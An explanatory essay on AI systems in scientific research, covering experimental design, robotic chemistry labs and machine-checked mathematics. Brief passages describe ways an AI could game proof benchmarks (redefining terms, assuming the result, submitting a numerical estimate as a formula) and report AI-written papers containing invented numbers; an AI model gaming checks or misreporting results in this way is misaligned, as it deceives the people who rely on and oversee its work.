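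Say the best electrolyte so far scores 10. One untested recipe will almost certainly score 11, so its expected improvement is about 1. Another will probably score 5, but has a 20% chance of scoring 20. Its expected improvement is 0.2 × 10, or 2, so the program tests the second recipe. Uncertainty about a recipe counts in its favor only if the recipe might beat the current best.

Finding the true theory may require a very different experiment. Suppose two explanations of conductivity both predict poor results from a recipe, but their predictions differ more for that recipe than for any other. Making it would be the best way to test them against each other, but Bayesian optimisation would not choose it. It also would not have chosen the gene-editing test of OTS167, because that test had no chance of producing a better drug.

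The mathematics of the two methods overlaps, and Rainforth and colleagues treat Bayesian optimisation as a special case of adaptive design. In some versions of Bayesian optimisation, the unknown is the location of the best candidate, so the program picks experiments for the information they give about that location. Which method suits a laboratory depends on whether it will stop once it has a good enough material, because an explanation is more likely than a record of successful recipes to carry over to the next material.

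### Letting a language model supply the theories and questions

Both methods need a list of possibilities and a way to calculate how probable each result is under each of them. Traditionally, a statistician wrote these by hand for every problem. Language models can now supply them in plain words. Choudhury and colleagues tested this on 20 Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions.

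Their system, BED-LLM, first has the language model list candidates for the correct answer. It then removes any candidate that doesn't fit the answers to earlier questions and treats the rest as equally likely. Next, the model writes a varied set of possible questions and estimates how likely each answer would be if each candidate were correct. Ordinary code uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain, and the system asks the question with the highest score.

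Across all the models and categories tested, the success rate averaged 37.4 percentage points higher than when the same model chose its questions freely. Choudhury and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, these were the percentages of 100 games won in each category:

| Rule for choosing the next question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
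|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks what it likes | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model writes out its reasoning first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| The model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Code picks the most unpredictable answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Code picks the highest expected information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The third row matters most for the design of research systems. The model had the same questions to choose from as the full system, but it chose much less well than a short calculation based on its own estimates. Using the full calculation also matters, at least for celebrities and things, where looking only for unpredictable answers lost 22 and 15 points respectively. Questions about people often have vague answers, so they can resemble experiment C.

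But the calculation is only as good as the beliefs it starts from. When Choudhury and colleagues left out the check against earlier answers, GPT-4o's success with animals fell from 93% to 25%, which is worse than when it chose questions without the calculation. Language models kept naming candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and gave too much probability to a few candidates. Choosing a theory and then a result should also give the same joint probabilities as choosing a result and then a theory, but with a language model the two orders can give different numbers. BED-LLM uses the order that relies on the model to estimate the chance of a yes or no, which is easier than estimating a probability for every candidate.

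A game is also much easier than laboratory work. Each question takes the same effort, and the answers, which came from another language model, were mostly clear. In a second test, the system asked simulated users five questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten. It again did better than free questioning, but by a smaller margin, and choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer brought no benefit.

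*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks closer to science. Its ten simulated environments are based on published scientific models, including models of predator and prey populations, the spread of a disease and patients' survival after surgery. A language model chooses an experiment, sees the result and continues for up to ten rounds, then predicts new results. Because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the simulations, they could calculate how informative each choice was and compare it with the best of 100 random experiments.

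All six models tested had trouble, though GPT-4o chose more informative experiments than the others. The models often did better when nobody told them what the numbers represented. A model that knew the subject might assume, for example, that a signal fades equally in all directions, and keep that assumption after the data had contradicted it. In an environment about choosing between money now and more money later, prediction errors grew as the models ran more experiments. Giving GPT-4o a tool for writing and fitting statistical models didn't reliably help, because GPT-4o tended to pick formulas that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

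These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably choose better. The benchmark also leaves out costs, so it can't show whether a model would make the mistake of buying 20 cheap experiments. In more recent work, as in BED-LLM, the language model proposes and code chooses. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) tested ways of choosing experiments in a side comparison, using an earlier version of its system. On BoxingGym and a second benchmark, final errors were lower when code chose experiments for the information they would provide than when it chose at random. Aiming for information about the model did better in that comparison than aiming directly for information about future predictions.

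### When every theory on the list is wrong

Expected information gain is an average over the results that the listed theories predict. If none of those theories is true, the average is over the wrong results, and you can't tell this from the formula.

If both theories are false and experiment A actually gives a positive result half the time, the method will still rate A at 0.531 bits and recommend it. Ten runs will usually produce a few more results of one kind than the other by luck. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 9 for each extra result, so six positives and four negatives put theory 1 ahead by 81 to 1. About three times out of four, ten runs will leave one of the false theories with a probability of at least 98.8%. The method will then recommend other experiments, because the question will appear almost settled.

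When a program chooses experiments based on a wrong assumption, its choices can make the mistake harder to find. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of a straight-line relationship. If a program assumes that a drug's effect rises in a straight line with the dose, the most informative doses for finding the slope are always the lowest and the highest available. This works if the line really is straight, but if the effect peaks in the middle, the program will never test the dose that would reveal it. Even a careless design would have spread some measurements across the range. In the worst cases, an adaptive method keeps repeating similar experiments and produces data of little use for anything else.

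Adding "something else" to the list only sometimes helps, because it usually predicts nothing definite, and without a prediction there is no number to put into Bayes' rule. It did help in the OTS167 case, where "the drug acts through some other protein" predicted that breaking the MELK gene would make no difference.

A better defence is to check whether the results were plausible under any of the theories. If either theory about experiment A were true, a split at least as even as six to four would turn up in only about 1.3% of sets of ten runs. The posterior doesn't show this because it only compares the theories with each other. Duraisamy argues more generally that discovery systems have to stay open to "surprise from reality itself", and that this will always require human judgement.

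*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes an automated system with such a check. The system keeps a pool of candidate equations, weights them by how well they explain the data, and picks experiments for which they make different predictions. It uses a language model only to propose new equations from the data when even the best existing one predicts badly. The new equations then join the pool and are weighted alongside the old ones.

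One of Murphy's tests used simulated chemical reactions whose speed could depend on seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. The system started with three measurements, chose 22 more and had to find the law governing the speed. In one run, the check failed after six measurements and again after 15. The second failure led the language model to propose an equation that sharply reduced the error. Overall, the system needed far fewer experiments than a rival that combines a language model with an automatic search for formulas. This comparison covers only the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which the rival could be scored at every stage.

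The system didn't always find the right law. For one reaction whose true speed follows a simple power of the concentration, after 15 measurements it chose an equation in which the speed levels off at high concentrations. Its error was 0.115, more than twice the pass mark of 0.05, while the rival's was 0.018. Another test, on simulated nerve cells, shows how much an assumption shared by the whole pool of equations can worsen predictions. For one type of cell, equations that allowed for random behaviour had a prediction error of 0.38, while those that didn't allow for it had an error of 7.41, even though both sets were based on the same experiments.

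All of Murphy's tests were simulations, where another measurement costs almost nothing and the true law is simple enough for someone to have written down. The check can also catch a wrong theory only in the range where someone has taken measurements, so if a program measures only the highest and lowest doses, a wrong theory may pass every time. Spending part of the budget on experiments that look uninformative, such as a few doses in the middle, is a cheap precaution. A failed check gives little indication of what the theory is missing, so the next theory still has to come from a scientist or from a language model that may be biased towards ideas already in the literature.

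## Running the experiments with robots

Another measurement took almost no effort in Murphy's simulations, but in a laboratory a person or a robot has to pick up the chemicals, mix them in the right order, heat them and find out what they turned into. Robots have done parts of this work for decades, usually following instructions a person wrote for one particular job. Language models can now write those instructions, so a robot can carry out an experiment proposed in plain words without a programmer.

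### From a proposal to a measurement

An early example is Coscientist, which Gabe Gomes and his group at Carnegie Mellon University built around language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* (2023), its software modules let it look up compounds, read the technical manuals for laboratory robots, write code to run the robots and analyse the data. In a few minutes it designed a procedure for palladium-catalysed cross-coupling, a way of joining carbon-based molecules that won its inventors the 2010 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The procedure worked the first time. Chemists already knew these reactions well, so the new part was turning published knowledge into commands for a robot.

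A robot first needs a protocol, a recipe complete enough for someone else to follow. A suggestion like "see whether this additive helps" becomes a protocol only once it includes the amounts, solvent, temperature, order of mixing and waiting time.

A program then has to convert the protocol into machine instructions. If the recipe calls for 1 micromole of a starting compound, and the robot has a solution of it at 0.5 moles per litre, the robot must transfer 2 microlitres. If the recipe also calls for a tenth as much catalyst, and the catalyst solution is a tenth as concentrated, the robot must transfer 2 microlitres of that too. The program repeats this calculation for every reaction, assigns each reaction to a well (a small hollow in a plastic plate) and puts the transfers in an order that the robot can carry out.

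After the reaction, instruments have to identify what is in each well. Maria, a platform from the Polish company Molecule.one, uses liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components, and mass spectrometry, which measures how heavy their molecules are. If a reaction was meant to remove an atom, the intended product will be lighter than the starting material by a known amount. According to Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships*, Maria's robotic laboratory can run 12,000 reactions a week, each a few drops or less. Molecule.one (2025) describes using mass-market or modified hardware, such as Opentrons robots, with its own software to interpret the readings.

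Before the results go back to the AI, a person or a program has to check whether they can be trusted. An empty well may mean the reaction doesn't work, or that a blocked pipette tip delivered nothing. Control wells help tell these apart, because if a reaction known to work also fails on the same plate, the problem is probably with the plate. Lin and colleagues used the same logic when they cut two genes that cells certainly need. Only results that pass the check should change anyone's mind about the hypothesis and shape the next proposal.

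### A new reaction in 31 days

On 2 October 2026, Google and Molecule.one connected Maria to Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, and asked the two systems to propose new research ideas. Earlier robotic laboratories had worked on scientists' ideas, but the companies wanted to know whether AI could supply a scientifically or commercially worthwhile one. They gave it some general guidance, as a professor might advise a graduate student. The fullest account is a TechCrunch report, which *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Dmytro Syzov, 2026) relays in Ukrainian.

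Gemini and Maria proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, leaving two common building blocks joined by a carbon–carbon bond. Chemists call such a precise change to a molecule's framework skeletal editing. The resulting structure occurs in many drugs and drug candidates, but making it often takes several separate operations. The plan was to save money by doing everything in one vessel, known as a one-pot method.

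The work went as follows.

| Date | Gemini, Maria and the robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 October | Produced the idea and a detailed plan within three days | Suggested looking at promising new reagents and required a one-pot method |
| 12 October | Planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes | Adjusted the plan |
| 14 October | Ran the experiments | |
| 20 October | Analysed the results: some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen was still there | Tested the products and found that two ingredients were incompatible |
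| Second round | Planned and ran 96 experiments, of which 37 worked | Ran several experiments themselves, then told the AI to replace the ingredient and adjust other conditions |
| One of the last runs | Ran seven one-pot experiments, of which six worked | |
| By 1 November | | Concluded that the reaction works with a wide range of starting compounds |

Each experiment in the first round tested a different pair of starting compounds, but nearly all 384 also contained the same two ingredients, which were incompatible. According to the team's preprint, neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. In effect, the plate tested the assumption that those two ingredients would work together hundreds of times. Mixing only those two in a few wells might have exposed the problem within a day or so, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

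As with the swapped labels in the previous section, a program that scores each experiment on its own can miss this unless it treats the ingredients' compatibility as one of the unknowns. One of the original experiments did work, and it left out the troublesome ingredient. That small amount of variety in the plan gave the chemists a working result to start from.

The improvement from 37 out of 96 to six out of seven doesn't show a learning curve, because the later experiments came after people had diagnosed the fault and everyone had seen which conditions worked. Seven experiments are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of the experiments the laboratory could have run, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%.

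The chemistry does seem useful. Inc. Russia reports that the project made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, though someone may have made them before. The reagent costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative, but it is still unknown whether the method will work on an industrial scale.

This was not a closed loop by the definition used here, because people stepped in between the plan and the robots, and again between the results and the next plan. The most valuable intervention was probably the diagnosis, which required chemists to run tests that Maria's analysis had not included. The team also found that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited. They thought that more computing power would fix some of the weaknesses, but that others would need better methods.

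Stan Kamil Jastrzębski, one of Molecule.one's founders, told TechCrunch that repeating thousands of cycles autonomously could eventually lead to "alien science", meaning entirely new ways of approaching questions. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also mentions that thousands of cycles could run in parallel. But if each cycle needed as much help as this one did, running thousands would require a very large number of chemists.

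### What the same laboratory did with GPT-5.4

Molecule.one had already completed a similar project with OpenAI in June 2026, which gives better evidence that the chemistry improved. They worked on Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to form bonds between carbon and nitrogen. As OpenAI points out, drug researchers can generally test only the molecules they can make or obtain, so an unreliable reaction can prevent them from testing a promising drug.

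GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, chose a difficult version of the reaction that joins molecules called sulfonamides and boronic acids. It suggested that mild oxidants similar to TEMPO would increase the yield, the share of the possible product that the reaction makes. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2% over two rounds and 10,080 reactions. The share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. TEMPO seems to help by suppressing a side reaction that destroys the boronic acid before it can bond with the sulfonamide.

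Human chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand at a larger scale. Yields were higher for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight. If the additive made no difference and each yield was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 3% of the time. According to R&D World, people could also reproduce most of the result outside the original laboratory with ordinary equipment.

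On Molecule.one's website, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* credits GPT-5.4 and Maria with picking the research area, generating and rating the proposals and running the experiments. Piotr Byrski, the company's chief executive, gave R&D World a fuller account of who did what. Scientists wrote the prompts, corrected details of the procedures and gave the final go-ahead for the experiments. Maria converted the chosen ideas into robot workflows, ran them and analysed the results. GPT-5.4 analysed the data again and proposed the second round. People did the checks by hand and wrote the paper.

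Byrski described TEMPO's use in this reaction as "underexplored", so the main contribution was testing it broadly. Four outside chemists agreed the work was new enough to publish. GPT-5.4's contribution would be easier to judge if a group of chemists had been given the same robots and the same 10,080 reactions without it, because a search of that size might have found a better additive regardless of who chose the candidates.

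### Closed loops with narrower questions

Robots were running complete loops before these projects, but people had usually settled the question first. In 2022, a team led by Martin Burke and Bartosz Grzybowski built a robot to find conditions for the Suzuki–Miyaura reaction, a widely used cross-coupling reaction, that would work for many different molecules. C&EN's *AI-based robot uncovers general reaction conditions for Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* reports that the researchers grouped similar molecules to reduce the number of combinations and gave some existing data to the program that chose the reactions. The robot ran each set of reactions, instruments measured the yields, and the program used those yields to choose the next set.

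After five rounds, Burke said, the team "pretty much knew all the answers", although the robot had tried only part of the range. It ran 528 reactions in total. The program often selected reactions that it predicted would fail, because the results would help show where the good conditions stopped. The team then tested the best conditions on reactions that had not been used in the search. The average yield was 46%, compared with 21% for the conditions in the literature.

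This robot could choose its next experiment without a person, but it could not change the question it was studying. Gemini and Maria had a far wider choice of topics and needed people at almost every step. The difference makes sense because engineers can prepare the equipment, chemicals and measurements in advance for a fixed question, but not for every reaction an AI might choose.

Such machines have a longer history in biology. Ross King, now a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, developed the idea of a general-purpose robot scientist. His first, Adam, was built to run experiments and generate new knowledge by itself, and he designed the second, Eve, for drug discovery. In September 2026, Karin Wik announced in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that King's group had updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning,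 in which a program derives conclusions from stored facts using fixed logical rules.

The renewed Eve studies brewer's yeast. The researchers gave it the yeast's genome, a description of its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. It searches this material for promising questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its model of the yeast. One of the researchers, Ievgeniia Tiukova, says there is too much information for a person to analyse. Yeast is a convenient subject for a closed loop because biologists have studied it so thoroughly that the reasoning program has more facts to work from than it would for an obscure microbe.

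Wik describes the system as needing minimal human intervention. King and Tiukova expect such systems to take over routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses, but they expect people to keep setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics.

### Whether A-Lab's materials were new

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and baking them. In 2023, researchers gave it a list of compounds that computer calculations had suggested would be stable, some of them from Google DeepMind. The lab's software used the scientific literature to plan recipes, robots carried them out, and the software changed the recipes that failed.

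According to Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*, the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 compounds, or 71%. That is about six experiments for each compound it attempted. Yan Zeng, one of its developers, said a person usually takes a day or two to do one or two such experiments.

Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Patrick Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the *Nature* paper was later corrected. The more recent TechCrunch report gives the result as 36 of 57 compounds, or 63%, which is probably the corrected count.

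Such a dispute can arise partly because of how the A-Lab identifies its products. It uses X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with the one expected for the intended compound. But similar crystals can have very similar patterns, and a baked powder often contains several compounds. A good match is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the robots made the right material.

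To show that a material is new, someone has to search the literature for earlier reports of it, including reports under another name or formula. An X-ray measurement can't show whether anyone has made the material before. A compound may be missing from the database that supplied the targets even though chemists made it long ago.

The objections matter less for the claim that robots can run a laboratory day and night. The A-Lab did mix, bake and measure hundreds of samples, with software choosing the next recipe. But wrongly counting a failure as a success also affects later recipes, because the software uses the result to plan them. The faster the laboratory runs, the more recipes it may choose based on the mistake before a person looks at the data.

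### Faults, awkward instruments and noisy results

Three years after it opened, the A-Lab still depends on people to keep it running. Sisson reports that it works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container stops the work, and the robots can't always restart it. When they can't, even in the middle of the night, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

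Many instruments also have no way for another machine to operate them. Early on, the A-Lab's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Byrski told TechCrunch that ordinary laboratories are designed around people, and that trying to automate them reveals problems nobody had paid attention to. Automating one step often just moves the delay to an adjacent step. Molecule.one tried to avoid this by designing its laboratory for AI models to use from the start.

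A fault that stops the robots is easy to notice, so the worse faults are those that let the robots carry on and leave the records looking normal. If a tip is blocked, for example, the robot may log a delivery of 2 microlitres when the well received nothing. A chemist at the bench might see that the well was dry, but a language model reading the log would find no sign of the error.

In the previous section's example, experiment A comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other. Suppose that one well in five silently fails and reads as negative. A positive result still raises the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%, because silent failures never produce positives. A negative result should lower it only to about 23%, because the well may have failed, but a program that doesn't account for the failures will lower it to 10%. Even a program that accounts for them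 correctly will gain only 0.34 bits from the experiment on average, instead of 0.53.

Random measurement error can mislead the program choosing the next experiments, even when every part works. Suppose a plate has 96 wells, each testing different conditions, and the true yield is 20% in all of them, but the readings have a typical error of 5 percentage points. The best-looking well will show a yield of about 32% on average, though it is no better than the others. A program that builds its next round around that well will be responding to random error. Testing 24 sets of conditions in four wells each, and averaging the readings, would bring the best-looking result down to about 25%, but the plate would then cover only a quarter as many conditions.

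Byrski warned R&D World that yields from microlitre-sized reactions also tend to read lower than those from larger ones, so the average of 25.2% in the June project may understate what a chemist would get in a flask. Repeating the measurement in the same tiny wells would not reveal this bias, because every repeat would share it. The checks by hand were therefore needed to detect it, as well as to catch lucky results.

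All this checking adds to a wait that is already much longer than the AI's planning time. Maria planned the 384 experiments in half an hour, but its analysis wasn't finished until eight days later. At that rate, only three or four rounds fit in a month, so a badly designed plate can waste about eight days even if the chemicals are cheap.

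## Research that can be done entirely on a computer

Research in mathematics, machine learning and the analysis of existing data doesn't need robots, so laboratory equipment faults and delays don't slow it down. A language model can read the papers, write and run the programs, and write up the findings within hours. Checking whether the findings are right takes longest, and AI has made the most progress where a computer can do the checking too.

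A reliable check that takes little effort matters because most attempts at a hard problem fail. Suppose an AI tries 100 problems, solves three, and writes a confident solution to every one. A program that checks solutions without error will pick out the three correct ones, and nobody has to read the other 97. A referee who accepts every correct solution but misses the error in 5% of the wrong ones has to read all 100. The referee will accept about eight, of which about five are wrong.

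The strongest check on a result is a formal proof, which a computer verifies step by step. Programs that test a specific answer are weaker, statistical analysis is weaker still, and expert review is the slowest check and the hardest to repeat.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Someone states a claim in it, a person or an AI writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms.

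The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to test models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues Erdős's many hundreds of problems on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures for an AI to prove or disprove.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes several ways an AI could try to cheat such a test, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or adding the result as an assumption. The paper's checker takes only the text of the proof from the AI. It compares the claim and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

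Five models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. Across all attempts, including the first, it solved five problems.

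| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of these problems on every attempt, while all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed, so success seems to have depended more on the problem than on luck. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, though no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts, but mathematicians didn't have to read them.

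The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. For example, an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, announced in May 2026, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain.

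The September results were also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month. The solutions in that release did not come from runs under Epoch AI's fixed budget, so the 17 can't be compared with Astra's two as a success rate.

A proof can pass a formal check but prove the wrong statement, so a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI worked on an Erdős problem where "density" could mean three things. The AI disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third version is still open.

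Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers Bloom had missed, which was useful but not a discovery.

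### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems, though some results are only partial solutions. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service.

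About 42% of the main results in the AI mathematical work OpenAI published came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could have problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, and it revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without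 Lean proofs.

OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the group as confirming the breakthroughs, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said taking part did not amount to validating them.

It is also hard to tell how the model got its results. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, since readers can't tell from the successes alone which kinds of problem it still can't solve.

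Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when a magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model also chose what to study, which people did for Robin and the A-Lab.

### Correct proofs that people can't follow

One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even getting close to the best answer is very hard for a computer. It has a Lean proof, but the day after the release, no person seemed to have understood the argument. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask Astra to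 gather the main claims from different parts of it. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper invoked earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out using it. She still thought there was a lot to learn from the paper.

Opinions of the other manuscripts vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the solution to one of his favourite problems. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, called the release the start of a new era.

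A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to show that they can, and comes with a written proof and a Lean version. The mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct, but James Maynard of Oxford says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to get any understanding from the proof's 166 pages.

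Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code does not match the written argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different proof. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The Lean check would then support the answer without showing that the 166-page written argument is right, which matters to anyone who wants to build on its method.

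The same difficulty arose with the next prize problem. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists checked whether the formal statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to understand fully. The result covers only the first half of the prize problem. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, called it a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

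Other AI proofs have been easier to build on. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, claims that the unit distance disproof inspired further work within about three months.

### Answers that a program can test

Some mathematical problems are solved by constructing an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a network with certain properties. The AI produces a candidate, and a short program tests it. This avoids the labour of a formal proof, but it doesn't work for most open problems, which require a proof of a general statement. The test also can't show that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in one such collection have no solution of the required kind.

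The tests can be faulty. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a benchmark that accepts a formula for an unknown quantity if it agrees with a very precise numerical estimate. An AI could pass by submitting the estimate itself, so a language model has to check answers for such tricks. Even without tricks, a match is strong evidence rather than proof that the formula is right. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its own collection because the test programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

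Machine-learning research depends heavily on a looser test of this sort. A researcher changes how a neural network learns, trains it, and measures its errors on data not used in training. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the whole process with a system called the AI Scientist. A language model starts with a working program that people wrote, proposes changes, searches the literature to see whether they are new, edits the code and runs it. It then draws the graphs and writes a paper, which a language model reviews in a separate call. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper.

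Beel, Kan and Baumgart independently tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Coding errors caused 42% of the experiments to fail. These failures were easy to catch because the program crashed or produced no result. Other experiments ran but gave misleading results, and some papers contained invented numbers. The literature search also labelled established methods as new, including the common practice of training a network on small batches of data. A test score doesn't show whether an idea is new, and it doesn't help readers if the paper reports a different score.

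### Finding patterns in data

Analysing data involves more judgement. Code can run without errors and still compare the wrong groups or subtract the wrong background. For example, Finch and a human analyst estimated very different effects of ripasudil from the same data.

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, built Kosmos for longer investigations. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad aim. For up to 12 hours, it runs many data analyses and literature searches in parallel, records the results in a shared summary, and uses the summary to choose the next tasks. Its final report links each statement to the code or paper that is supposed to support it, which makes the statements easier to check.

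When the company introduced Kosmos in 2025, it had scientists check 102 statements from the system's reports. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the share varied by type of statement.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |

Scientists would most like to have the interpretations, but over 40% of them were wrong. A conclusion that depends on one statement of each type is even less reliable, since all three will be correct only about 41% of the time if the errors are independent. The sample is small, and newer versions may do better because the models have since improved. Still, a gap between calculation and interpretation is to be expected, because running code gives a model plenty of feedback on its calculations and almost none on what they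 mean.

A system that can run thousands of analyses also finds patterns by chance. If an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons where no real effect exists, and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a discovery. A report that mentions only that one would be misleading even if its code and arithmetic were correct. Edison Scientific says Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. The best protection is to test the pattern on data the system hasn't seen, from a new dataset or a new experiment.

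### What expert reviewers made of it

When no program can judge the whole result, people have to read it. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians gave four AI systems ten problems whose solutions the mathematicians had found but never published. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source, and two or three experts read each one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that received a passing grade. The referees could assess originality, clarity and citations, which Lean can't, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people have to repeat the review for each new system.

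In 2025, Sakana submitted work by a second version of the AI Scientist, which no longer needed people to write the starting program, to ordinary peer review. The team chose three of its papers and, with the organisers' agreement, sent them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper reported that a method for training neural networks had not worked as hoped. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do, and Sakana's researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. They also found citation mistakes, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author.

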